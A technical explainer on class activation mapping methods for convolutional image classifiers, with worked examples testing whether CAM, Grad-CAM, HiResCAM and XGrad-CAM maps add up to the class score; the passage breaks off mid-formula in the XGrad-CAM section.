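# Desirable properties of saliency maps and how class activation mapping methods meet them

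## How a class activation map is made

A saliency map is an array of numbers, usually displayed as a coloured overlay, that marks which parts of an image supposedly led a classifier to its output. Class activation mapping (CAM) methods make such maps from the intermediate values that a convolutional neural network computes. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla et al., 2015) introduced the first of these methods. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell et al., 2016) extended it to a much wider range of networks, and this version became one of the most popular ways to explain an image classifier.

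People use the maps to check what a model relies on. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from a search engine to tell doctors from nurses. Its maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The model had learned a gender stereotype from the training pictures. They balanced the pictures and trained a second model. Its maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves, and the model also generalised well to a balanced test set. How far such a diagnosis can be trusted depends on how closely the map reflects the network's computation, and that depends on how the map is calculated.

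### From image to score

A convolutional classifier is a stack of layers. Its input is an array of pixels, for example 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights, called a filter, across the array. At every position it multiplies the values under the window by the weights and adds up the products. Each filter thus produces a new array whose values are large wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. A ReLU function usually follows, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Every few layers, a pooling layer shrinks the arrays, often by keeping only the largest value in each small block.

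VGG-16, a standard network in this literature, has five blocks of two or three convolutional layers, with pooling after each block. The first four pooling steps each halve the height and width, reducing a 224 × 224 image to a 14 × 14 grid by the last convolutional layer. ResNet-50, a later and deeper network, ends in a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels, one for each filter of the last layer. In a feature map, A_ijk is the value of channel k at row i and column j, and each position (i,j) is a grid cell.

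Each cell of the 14 × 14 grid sits over a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, but its value can depend on many more. All the pixels that can affect a cell make up its receptive field, which tends to be very large in a deep network. CAM methods still treat each cell as representing the patch beneath it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), calls this a huge leap of trust. The book's partial defense is that convolution keeps spatial order, so if a pattern moves to the right in the image, its trace moves to the right in the grid.

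Everything between the chosen layer and the output is the head. In VGG-16 the head has three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the values in the layer before, with ReLUs in between. The head of ResNet-50 is far simpler: it averages each channel over the grid and passes the averages through one linear layer. Both heads end in one number per class, the score y^c for class c, also known as the logit. A last function, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

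P_c = exp(y^c) / Σ_d exp(y^d)

where the sum runs over all classes d. The probability of "cat" can therefore fall because the score for "dog" rose, while the score for "cat" stayed where it was. CAM methods work with the score, before softmax mixes the classes together.

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) split a network of this type into two functions. The first maps the image to the feature map, and the second maps the feature map to the score. This is convenient because a CAM method needs only the second function and its input.

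### Pixel gradients and grid cells

An older kind of saliency map works on the pixels directly, measuring how much the score would change if one pixel changed by a tiny amount. In an example from Mucsányi and colleagues, a pixel's red value goes from 232 to 233 and the output for "cat" falls from 96.5% to 96.4%. Dividing the change in output by the change in the pixel gives approximately the gradient of the output at that pixel. Testing every pixel this way would take more than 50,000 runs of the network for a 224 × 224 image, but backpropagation, the procedure used to compute gradients in training, computes them all in one forward and one backward pass. The map shows the size of each pixel's gradient, for instance the largest absolute value among its three colours.

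Gradient maps have the full resolution of the image, but they are noisy. Selvaraju and colleagues also found that some popular variants hardly depend on the class. In a photograph with a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical. A CAM map is coarse because it assigns one number to each grid cell, but it combines the channels differently for each class. In the same photograph, the CAM map for each animal covered that animal. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (Kim, Koo and colleagues, 2020) similarly describes gradient maps as detailed and CAM maps as showing rough shapes.

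The word "gradient" causes some confusion because Grad-CAM also uses gradients. It computes them with respect to the feature map and doesn't carry them back to the pixels.

### The original derivation

Zhou and colleagues started from networks with the simplest possible head. Global average pooling reduces each channel to a single number F_k, and one linear layer then forms the score as a weighted sum of these numbers:

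F_k = Σ_ij A_ijk

y^c = Σ_k w_k^c F_k

The weight w_k^c comes from training and expresses how strongly channel k counts for or against class c. Substituting the first line into the second gives a double sum, and since the order of addition makes no difference, the two sums can change places:

y^c = Σ_k w_k^c Σ_ij A_ijk = Σ_ij Σ_k w_k^c A_ijk

The inner sum on the right now belongs to a single cell. Zhou and colleagues took it as the value of the map there:

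L_ij = Σ_k w_k^c A_ijk

This derivation is exact. The head is linear, so the score is a sum of contributions from cells, and the map lists them. Zhou and colleagues left out the bias, a constant that a linear layer normally adds to each score, because it had little or no effect on classification.

For example, suppose a grid has four cells and two channels, and the weights for some class are 2 for the first channel and −1 for the second.

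| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Grid map L_ij |
|---|---|---|---|
| top left | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| top right | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| bottom left | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Sum | 6 | 4 | 8 |

Pooling first gives 2 × 6 − 1 × 4 = 8. Weighting first and adding up the cells gives 8 as well.

The formula for F_k above is a sum, although the operation has "average" in its name. Zhou and colleagues wrote it that way, and Kim and colleagues follow them. Selvaraju and colleagues and Mucsányi and colleagues use a true mean, dividing the sum by Z, the number of cells (196 for a 14 × 14 grid, 49 for 7 × 7). With a mean, the example's score is 2, but the map still totals 8 if its formula stays the same, so its total is Z times the score. The picture looks the same under both conventions, but comparing the map's total with the score requires knowing which one applies.

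The network can apply the weights before pooling, because the order doesn't affect the result. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a version of ResNet-50 that first applies the linear layer to every cell, as a 1 × 1 convolution, and then pools. The predictions do not change, and the network computes the maps for all 1,000 classes as part of making a prediction, in a layer of 1,000 × 7 × 7 values.

### Grad-CAM

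Original CAM works only for a network whose head is pooling followed by one linear layer. Most networks of the time had a different head, so Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild the ones they used. They removed the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGGnet and the last few convolutional layers of GoogLeNet. They then added a convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, followed by pooling and a linear layer, and trained the result further on 1.3 million images. Removing layers also kept the grid fine, at 13 × 13 or 14 × 14 cells.

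Rebuilding the networks made them somewhat less accurate. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, the share of images for which the top answer was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet, from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers to the rebuilt AlexNet lowered its error to 44.9%. Another drawback is that the map explains the rebuilt network, even if the user wanted to understand the original.

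Selvaraju and colleagues wanted a method that leaves the network alone. With a more complicated head there are no weights w_k^c to read off, so they put gradients in their place. The gradient ∂y^c/∂A_ijk is the rate at which the score changes when channel k changes slightly at cell (i,j). Grad-CAM averages it over all positions to get one weight per channel, and then proceeds as CAM does:

α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y^c/∂A_ijk

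L_ij = ReLU( Σ_k α_k^c A_ijk )

Grad-CAM works with any differentiable head and needs no retraining, only one forward pass and a backward pass through the head. It also works when the output is not a class. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that answers questions about pictures and asked for the colour of a fire hydrant. The map for the answer "red" covered the red lower part of the hydrant, and the map for "yellow" covered the yellow cap.

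On a network with the simple head, Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM, apart from the ReLU and possibly a constant factor. If the pooling is a sum, the gradient of the score with respect to channel k is w_k^c at every cell, so its average is also w_k^c. If the pooling is a mean, the gradient is w_k^c/Z, so every value in the map is divided by Z. The four cells of the example then become 2, −0.25, 0.75 and −0.5 before the ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues state in their main text that the two sets of weights are equal, but clarify in their appendix that they are equal up to a constant, which disappears when the map is normalised for display.

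For a non-linear head, the gradients generally differ from cell to cell and hold only for small changes to the current feature map. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore call the weight α_k^c a partial linearization of the network above the chosen layer. Averaging the gradients is a separate choice that gives each channel a single weight for the entire grid, even if the head treats that channel differently in different parts of the grid.

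Grad-CAM users also have to choose a convolutional layer, whereas original CAM has to use the last one. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last one for Grad-CAM too, because its channels respond to features such as object parts and it still has a spatial layout, which fully connected layers lose. In their tests on AlexNet and VGG-16, maps from earlier layers located the object progressively worse.

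### From grid map to overlay

The grid map is a small table of positive and negative numbers, and few users see it. Several steps turn it into the familiar heat map.

The first step is rectification. Grad-CAM includes it in its formula as a ReLU, which sets negative cells to zero, so the example's map of 8, −1, 3 and −2 becomes 8, 0, 3 and 0. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only what supports the class, and they considered negative cells likely to belong to other objects in the image. As evidence, they drew a box around the strongest region of each map and compared it with boxes drawn by people. Without the ReLU, the error rate rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This error rate measures how well the map finds the object, but a network may well base its score on something else. Mucsányi and colleagues see little reason for the ReLU, since one common way of normalising a CAM map discards negative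 values anyway.

Normalisation then fits the values into a fixed range for display. Min–max normalisation subtracts the lowest value in the map and divides by the distance between the lowest and the highest:

(L_ij − min L) / (max L − min L)

The formula turns the rectified example into 1, 0, 0.375 and 0, and the unrectified map into 1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0. The alternative that Mucsányi and colleagues have in mind sets negative values to zero and divides by the maximum. If a rectified map has at least one cell equal to zero, both methods give the same result.

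Upsampling enlarges the grid map L_ij to a pixel map L_xy the size of the image. For VGG-16, this turns 196 values into 50,176. The usual method is bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between cell centres with weighted averages of the neighbouring values. Descriptions differ on the order of the steps, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues mention upsampling before normalisation.

Finally, software assigns a colour to each value, commonly red for the highest and blue for the lowest, and lays the result over the photograph as a transparent layer. As Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out, the user nearly always sees this overlay, whereas the formulas describe the grid map.

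For readers to treat the overlay as evidence about the network, the map should have four properties. Its values should add up to the score, so that each can count as a share of it (this is called conservation). They should also keep the score's scale, so that the same shade of red represents the same amount in two different images. The map should mark only places that the network used, and it should change when the network or the image changes.

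## What it means for a map to add up to the score

A grid map conserves the score if its values add up to it for every image:

Σ_ij L_ij = y^c

In the four-cell example, the values 8, −1, 3 and −2 add up to 8, which is the score when the head pools by summing. Rectification raises the total to 11, and normalisation then lowers it to 1.375. Conservation therefore holds for the raw grid map but usually not for the overlay that people look at.

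Many methods outside the CAM family use a version with a baseline, a reference image x₀ that stands for the absence of evidence, such as a black image:

Σ_i L_i = y^c(x) − y^c(x₀)

When a map is computed relative to a baseline image, its values must add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score. If a photograph scores 12 and a black baseline scores 3, the values must add up to 9. With a grey baseline that scores 5, they must add up to 7. The two versions of conservation, adding up to the score and adding up to the difference, are the same when the baseline scores zero.

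The obvious baseline for a CAM map is a feature map of all zeros. With sum pooling and a linear layer with bias b, the score is the total of the original CAM map plus b. The all-zero feature map has a score of b, so the CAM map meets the baseline version exactly and misses the plain version by b, the constant that Zhou and colleagues left out. This baseline is a state of the network, and there may be no image that produces it.

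### Origins of the idea

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, studied classifiers with a single output f(x), where a positive number means that the object is present. They wanted to write this output as a sum of pixel relevances, with positive values for evidence in favour and negative values for evidence against. Their method starts with the output and works backwards. Each unit distributes its relevance among the units that fed into it, for instance in proportion to activation times weight. If a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. No relevance appears or disappears on the way, so every layer has the same total:

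f(x) = … = Σ_d R_d^(l+1) = Σ_d R_d^(l) = … = Σ_d R_d^(1)

Bach and colleagues described the requirement that a map add up to the score as a conservation law. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) then turned it into a definition in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They call a heat map conservative if its values sum to the model's output f(x) for every input x, positive if no value is below zero, and consistent if it is both. A consistent map must therefore be zero everywhere when f(x) is zero. These definitions assume that the output is never negative, but a class score can be negative, and no positive map can add up to a negative score.

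Two years later Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients and used the name completeness. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the image x and collects the gradient along the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Adding the attributions over all pixels gives the integral of the rate at which f changes along the line from x′ to x, which is the total change f(x) − f(x′). Because each pixel's attribution is multiplied by its difference from the baseline, a black baseline gives every black pixel zero, however much the network depends on its being black. DeepLIFT, also from 2017, compares the network's activations with those for a reference input and distributes the difference in output across the inputs. The contributions therefore sum to that difference, a property called summation-to-delta.

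Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. For a model, the method adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. In any order, the changes sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the full input and the empty one, so the averages do too. Game theorists call this property efficiency. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses one definition to cover both integrated gradients and SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values. Under this definition, the values sum to f(x) minus the average output over a baseline distribution, which is usually a single example for integrated gradients and the training data for SHAP.

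The property entered the CAM literature under two names. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, required a CAM map to redistribute the class score and called this conservation. Kim and colleagues gave the equation Σ_ij L_ij = y^c as the goal of all CAM methods in a preprint the same year, and named the property conservativeness in the 2023 journal version. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation*, credit Kim and colleagues with the concept and extend it to networks that classify each pixel of an image separately. These networks produce a score for every output pixel, so each output pixel gets its own map, which must add up to that pixel's score. The maps for a region then add up to the sum of the region's scores.

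### Positions, channels and sensitivity

A CAM map starts from one number per cell and channel, the activation times its weight. The weights in the running example were 2 and −1. These products can be summed across channels or across cells.

| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Total for the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| top left | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| top right | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| bottom left | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| bottom right | 0 | −2 | −2 |
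| Total for the channel | 12 | −4 | 8 |

The row totals divide the score among positions, and the column totals divide it among channels. Some methods focus on the channel totals. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, for instance, models the network as a linear function of variables that record which channels are present. But correct channel totals do not determine the value at each position. If we spread each channel's total evenly over the grid, every cell receives 3 from channel 1 and −1 from channel 2. The channel totals are still 12 and −4, and the score is still 8, but every cell of the map now has the value 2.

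Fu and colleagues paired conservation with a requirement about channels that they call sensitivity. If setting channel k to zero lowers the score by some amount, the channel's total in the map should equal that amount:

y^c(A) − y^c(A without channel k) = Σ_ij w_k^c A_ijk

They take the term "sensitivity" from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who used it for a much weaker property: if the image and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must receive a non-zero value. Plain gradients can violate this requirement. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, repeat the standard example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, but the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 assign the feature a value of 1. Completeness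 requires this value because x is the only feature and must account for the whole difference in output.

The stronger sensitivity of Fu and colleagues can contradict conservation. Consider a head whose score is the larger of two channel values, both equal to 5. A ReLU network can compute this, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). Removing either channel leaves the score at 5, so sensitivity requires a total of zero for each channel, while conservation requires the two totals to add up to 5. If the score is the smaller of the two values instead, removing either channel lowers the score by 5, so sensitivity requires totals that add up to 10. On a linear head without bias, both requirements can be met. For other heads, Fu and colleagues look for weights that make both errors small.

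### Why one would want conservation

Without conservation, a cell value of 3 shows little more than how the cell ranks against others, since multiplying the whole map by ten would leave the picture unchanged. If the map conserves the score, a value of 3 can stand for three units of it. A user can then add up the background cells to find how much of the score came from the background. In the example, the left column contributes 11 and the right column −3. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues argue that comparing maps from different layers or networks is questionable without such amounts.

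This argument depends on three conditions: the score is the quantity that needs explaining, it divides into parts that each belong to a location in the image, and the map counts every part exactly once. Kim and colleagues describe the last condition as preventing redundancy and deficiency.

Including every part of a score in the map is difficult because some parts have no location. Bach and colleagues discuss a model that adds one term per input and a bias b. They assign each of the V inputs its own term plus an equal share of the bias, b/V. If two inputs have terms of 3 and −1 and there is no bias, their relevances are 3 and −1. With a bias of 10, the relevances become 8 and 4. They still add up to the score, but the second input now appears to support the class even though its own term counted against it. The baseline version avoids this problem here because the bias is in both scores and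 cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

The assumption that a score divides into parts holds for a linear head but fails for one that takes the larger of two values. When both values are 5, nothing in the network's computation determines which one supplied the score of 5. Shapley values resolve the tie by convention, assigning 2.5 to each. They assign the same values when the head takes the smaller value instead. Both attributions add up to the score, but they hide a difference between the heads: setting one channel to zero leaves the first head's score at 5 and reduces the second's to 0.

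Contributions can be read as percentages of a positive score only if none of them are negative. In the example, the left column contributes 11 units to a score of 8, or 137.5%, which is arithmetically correct but not useful as a percentage. If one region contributes 100 and another −99, the score is 1 and the first region's share is 10,000%. Montavon and colleagues note that maps without negative values assume an image without contradictory evidence.

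### How little the equation demands

Conservation is one equation for the whole grid. A 14 × 14 map has 196 values, and once 195 of them are chosen freely, the last one can always make the total come out right. Montavon and colleagues give two extreme cases. One map gives every pixel an equal part of the output:

L_ij = y^c / Z

in the notation for a grid of Z cells. The other gives the entire output to the first pixel. Both conserve on every image, and neither depends on where anything is in the picture. Any other map can also be made to conserve afterwards, by multiplying it by a suitable factor (unless its total is zero) or by spreading the shortfall evenly over the cells.

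Bach and colleagues describe a less obvious failure, in which a rule divides the output among the inputs in proportion to the absolute value of each one's term. If the terms are 3 and −1 and the bias is zero, the output is 2, and the inputs receive 1.5 and 0.5. This map varies between images and gives larger values to inputs that matter more, but it presents the second input's evidence against the class as evidence for it. Bach and colleagues concluded that a decomposition with the right total is neither unique nor guaranteed to be meaningful.

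Montavon and colleagues doubt that a list of explicit properties could ever single out the good maps. They think the choice of algorithm has to narrow the options further, with properties such as conservation serving as checks on the algorithm. This seems right for CAM. A map that adds up to the score is useful evidence when the match follows from how the head computes the score, as in the derivation by Zhou and colleagues, but the match is worthless if someone has adjusted the map to produce it.

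### The score has no natural zero

In the classifiers that Bach and colleagues studied, an output of zero marks the point of greatest uncertainty, so dividing up the output means dividing up the distance from that point. A network with many classes and a softmax has no such point. Adding the same number t to all its scores multiplies every exponential by exp(t), and this factor cancels:

exp(y^c + t) / Σ_d exp(y^d + t) = exp(y^c) / Σ_d exp(y^d)

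Scores of 8, 5 and 1 give probabilities of about 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.1%. Scores of 0, −3 and −7 give exactly the same probabilities. A conserving map for the top class must total 8 with the first set of scores and 0 with the second.

The number t may vary from image to image, and then the shift can change the map's pattern as well as its total. In the running example, which has the original CAM head, the class in question has weights 2 and −1. If we subtract 2 from the first weight of every class and add 1 to the second, all the scores for a given image change by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. But the class in question now has weights 0 and 0, so its score is zero and its map, which had a peak of 8 at the top left, is zero in every cell. The new map conserves, because its total and the score are both zero.

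Subtracting a baseline would remove a shift that is the same for all images, but not this one, which is zero on the all-zero feature map. Training also helps little, because the usual loss for such classifiers depends only on the probabilities, so fitting the labels cannot favour one network over the other. A penalty on large weights might favour one, but for reasons unrelated to the image.

A user cannot conclude from the map that the network chose the class because of the top-left cell, since a network with identical choices has a blank map. The map can still reasonably be defended as a description of how one score is computed, because the two networks do compute different things. The difference between the maps for two classes, L_ij^c − L_ij^d, is safer to interpret because the shift changes both maps by the same pattern and leaves their difference unchanged. If each map adds up to its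 class score, the difference map adds up to y^c − y^d, which equals the logarithm of P_c/P_d and so is determined by the network's behaviour.

### Completeness against weak dependence

Srinivas and Fleuret proved that completeness conflicts with another reasonable property. Their result concerns piecewise-linear functions, which include all ReLU networks. The space of inputs falls into regions U_i, and within each region the function is linear:

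f(x) = w_i · x + b_i

A saliency map has weak dependence if it is constant within a region and determined by w_i and b_i alone, so that inputs to which the same linear formula applies have the same explanation. Gradient maps satisfy this. Srinivas and Fleuret also define a map as complete if some fixed function φ recovers the output from the map and the input, φ(S(x), x) = f(x), for all functions f and inputs x. The map's values need not sum to anything. Even with this loose definition of completeness, no saliency map can have both properties in general.

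The proof works by counting dimensions. For an input with D values, the linear formula has D weights and one bias, or D + 1 numbers, while the map has only D. If the map depends on the formula alone, two different formulas must share a map, and φ would have to return two different outputs for the same map and input. For example, 2x + 1 and 2x + 7 both have gradient 2, so φ cannot recover both outputs from the gradient and x. The proof relies on the unstated assumption that the map varies continuously with the weights and bias, since a discontinuous code could pack D + 1 real numbers into D. Adding a baseline does not remove the conflict in general, though Srinivas and Fleuret list two exceptions: networks without biases, and cases where the image and baseline lie in the same linear region.

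Integrated gradients are complete, so they cannot satisfy weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret show this with a function equal to x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and to 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ and x₂ get values of 10 and 6 at the point (4, 4), 4 and 4 at (2, 2), and 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). The ranking changes even though x₁ has three times the weight of x₂ at all three points, because the path from the baseline first crosses the region where x₂ has the larger weight.

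The theorem applies to CAM if we treat the feature map as the input and the head as the function. A CAM map has far fewer numbers than the D in the proof (196 for VGG-16, compared with about 100,000 activations), so it cannot combine conservation with weak dependence either. CAM maps lack weak dependence because CAM methods multiply by the activations, which makes the map change whenever the activations do, even if the head applies the same linear formula. CAM maps can therefore still conserve the score, but a map that does so cannot be read as a picture of the head's weights.

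Srinivas and Fleuret's own solution gives the biases separate entries. For a ReLU network, the input times its gradient plus the biases times their gradients equals the output exactly. This representation is complete and weakly dependent, but it is no longer one value per pixel, and compressing it into a single map for display loses the guarantee.

### Attributions and what-if questions

People often read a high value in a saliency map as a sign that changing the feature would change the output, and a value of zero as a sign that it would not. Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether complete attributions support such inferences. In their setting, a user wants to know how a model behaves when feature j moves within a distance δ of its current value. The user has to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. Their theorem concerns the probability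 of recognising each behaviour correctly, in each case for the least favourable model. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, which is the same total that a coin flip gives.

The result requires the method to be complete in the baseline sense and linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of functions of each feature, every feature gets the value it would get from its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The baseline must also put some weight on values of feature j outside the interval of width 2δ. The class of models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the interval with a two-piece linear function outside it, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do. The result does not apply to linear models.

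A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. If f is flat around x, bending it far away from x until the average falls by one raises the attribution by one, even though the function near x has not changed. In the same way, a rising function and a falling one can receive identical attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features, so it also applies when patches are used instead of pixels.

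A worst case over all models might never arise in practice, so experiments on tabular and image data also tested the methods on ten trained networks per dataset. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at telling whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. On simple tabular data, gradients and two other local methods could do better. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was comparable to guessing. Completeness can't fully explain the image results, because plain gradients are not complete and also failed.

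The theorem does not apply to most CAM maps. With a head like ResNet-50's, the score is a linear function of the feature map, and linear models are exempt. If a map for such a model conserves the score, setting a cell of the feature map to zero lowers the score by exactly that cell's value in the map. For a non-linear head, the theorem would cover SHAP or integrated gradients applied to the activations. Grad-CAM and the gradient-times-activation map use only the gradients at the current feature map and no baseline, so they do not satisfy the theorem's definition of completeness.

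The false inferences are still possible when the map adds up to the score. Suppose the head outputs the larger of two cell values, 5 and 4. The gradient is 1 for the first cell and 0 for the second, so the gradient-times-activation map is 5 and 0, which adds up to the score of 5. Erasing the first cell lowers the score by only 1, because the head then outputs the second cell's value of 4. Raising the second cell from 4 to 6 raises the score to 6, although that cell's value in the original map is zero.

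## Which class activation methods add up to the score

The original CAM map adds up to the score, apart from a bias, because its head is linear. Most other methods in the family also work with heads that have several layers and ReLUs, and they compute their weights in different ways, so whether their maps add up to the score depends on both the head and the weights. All totals below are for the grid map before rectification, which can only raise a total.

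### The condition on the head

Suppose we double every activation in the chosen layer. A linear layer without biases then doubles its output. ReLU does the same, and so does max-pooling, since the largest of several doubled values is twice the old largest value. A head that consists only of such layers therefore doubles the score, and the same goes for any positive factor t:

y(tA) = t · y(A)

Here y is the score of one class, without the index c. Mathematicians call a function with this property homogeneous of degree one, and Euler's theorem about such functions takes one step. Differentiate both sides with respect to t and set t = 1. The right side becomes y(A). On the left, each activation contributes its own value times the gradient g_ijk = ∂y/∂A_ijk, so

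Σ_ijk g_ijk A_ijk = y

The left side is the sum of all values in the gradient-times-activation map, L_ij = Σ_k g_ijk A_ijk. For this kind of head, those values add up exactly to the score.

We can use one small example for all the methods. The feature map has one channel and two cells with activations A = (1, 3), and the head computes the score y = 2A₁ + 0·A₂ = 2. The gradient is (2, 0), so gradient times activation gives the map (2, 0), which adds up to the score of 2.

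The theorem also requires the whole score to come through the chosen layer. A ResNet has shortcuts that carry values past a few convolutions and add them back afterwards. If we choose a convolution inside such a block, the part of the score that comes through the shortcut is missing from the map. For example, if the layer contributes 2 and the shortcut contributes 6, the score is 8 but the map adds up to 2. Choosing the output of the whole block, after the addition, avoids this.

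Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid also break the condition. The simplest curved head squares its input. At A = 3 the score is 9 and the gradient is 6, so gradient times activation is 18, twice the score. If the head computes a cosine similarity, doubling the activations leaves the similarity unchanged, so by the same differentiation the map adds up to zero, whatever the similarity is. Curved functions break the condition only if they are in the head. A network can use them in every convolutional block and still have a linear head after its last feature map.

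### The effective bias

Real heads usually have biases. Fu and colleagues proved for feature maps the identity that Srinivas and Fleuret used for inputs. In a network whose only non-linearities are ReLUs (they allow pooling too), the score is

y = Σ_ijk g_ijk A_ijk + ε

ε = Σ_t Σ_j (∂y/∂u_j^t) b_j^t

where the sum runs over every unit u_j^t in the layers t after the chosen one, and b_j^t is that unit's bias. The proof starts at the score and works backwards. Each unit equals its inputs times their gradients, plus its own bias. Substituting this into the formula for the layer above, with the chain rule, moves the formula down one layer and adds one layer's biases to ε. The induction assumes that each layer takes its input only from the layer before, so it doesn't cover shortcuts around the chosen layer.

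The remainder ε is the effective bias. It changes from image to image because a bias contributes to the score only if its unit is active. For example, if a head has one activation and computes y = 3·ReLU(2A − 1), then at A = 1 the score is 3 and the gradient is 6. Gradient times activation is therefore 6, and the bias of −1 is multiplied by 3, so ε = −3. At A = 0.4 the ReLU outputs zero, so the score, the gradient and the effective bias are all zero.

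Kim and colleagues arrived at the same map by a Taylor expansion. They wrote the score as a constant C, plus the gradients times the activations, plus terms of second and higher order. They assumed that piecewise-linear functions approximate the usual activation functions, which removes the higher-order terms. They also dropped C, reporting that they had confirmed it was insignificant, but gave no figures.

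This derivation doesn't specify where the gradients are evaluated. A Taylor expansion in powers of A uses the gradients at A = 0, whereas the map uses those at the current feature map. For example, y = ReLU(A − 1) has a score of 2 at A = 3, but the function is flat around zero, so every term of the expansion there is zero, including C. The gradient at A = 3 is 1, so the gradient times A is 3, and a constant of −1 is needed to reach the score. The derivation holds if C is the intercept of the linear piece that contains the current feature map, which is the effective bias. Dropping the higher terms is then exact for a ReLU head and approximate for smooth activation functions. C has to be measured to determine whether it is small.

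Fu and colleagues calculated ε/y for 1,000 images at the last spatial layer of AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception-v3 and ResNet-101, and found that the average was small for every network. This average can be small even when individual values are large, because positive and negative values cancel. Their later test of XGrad-CAM is more informative because it averages absolute errors.

### One map with two names

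HiResCAM and the Extended-CAM method of Kim and colleagues both use the gradient-times-activation map. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) introduced HiResCAM and applied a ReLU to the result, a step that Extended-CAM omits. The two methods also enlarge the map differently.

Draelos and Carin's proof concerns networks that end in a single fully connected layer, where the gradient of the score with respect to an activation is that activation's weight. The map therefore groups the terms of the weighted sum by position, and its total is the score minus the class bias. The proof does not cover heads with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16's. It guarantees which places the map marks, which is a stricter requirement than a correct total. Fu and colleagues' result covers only the total but applies to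 more networks. For any ReLU head without shortcuts around the chosen layer, the map adds up to y − ε.

### Why Grad-CAM misses the total

Grad-CAM replaces the gradients in each channel with their average. In the two-cell example, the gradients 2 and 0 average to 1, so the map is (1, 3) and adds up to 4, twice the score.

The size of the error has a simple general form. Write ḡ_k and Ā_k for the averages of the gradient and the activation over the Z cells of channel k. Grad-CAM gives every activation in the channel the weight ḡ_k, and the activations sum to Z·Ā_k, so the map's total is

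Σ_ij L_ij = Σ_k Z ḡ_k Ā_k

The gradient-times-activation map instead adds up to Z times the average of the products. The average of a product minus the product of the averages is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be large in the same places. Hence

Σ_ijk g_ijk A_ijk − Σ_ij L_ij = Z Σ_k Cov_ij(g_ijk, A_ijk)

In the example, the average product is 1 and the product of the averages is 1 × 2 = 2, so the covariance is −1. Multiplying it by the number of cells, 2, gives −2, which is the score of 2 minus Grad-CAM's total of 4. The covariance is negative because the larger activation is in the cell where the gradient is zero. If the activations were (3, 1) instead, the score would be 6 and Grad-CAM's total would still be 4.

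In the original CAM architecture, the gradient is the same at every cell of a channel. A constant has zero covariance with anything, so the gap disappears. XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM also reduce to original CAM here, up to the constant Z, as Fu and colleagues and Draelos and Carin prove. With mean pooling, all three gradient methods add up to the score minus the class bias.

The gap can also be zero by coincidence. With activations of (2, 2) in the two-cell example, the score is 4 and Grad-CAM's map is (2, 2). The map adds up to the score, but half of the total lies in a cell that has zero weight in the head. Covariances of opposite sign in different channels can also cancel, which makes the gap zero.

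Fu and colleagues measured the error for VGG-16 on the ImageNet validation images. For each image, they took the highest-scoring class and divided the absolute difference between its score and the map's total by the absolute score. Grad-CAM's error averaged 0.303, or about 30% of the score.

### XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM

XGrad-CAM keeps one weight per channel, but chooses the weights so that the total comes out right. Fu and colleagues started from their two requirements, conservation and sensitivity. Let s_k = Σ_ij A_ijk be the sum of channel k's activations, and let d_k be the amount by which the score falls when channel k is set to zero. They looked for the weights w_k that minimise

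|y − Σ_k w_k s_k| + Σ_k |d_k − w_k s_k|

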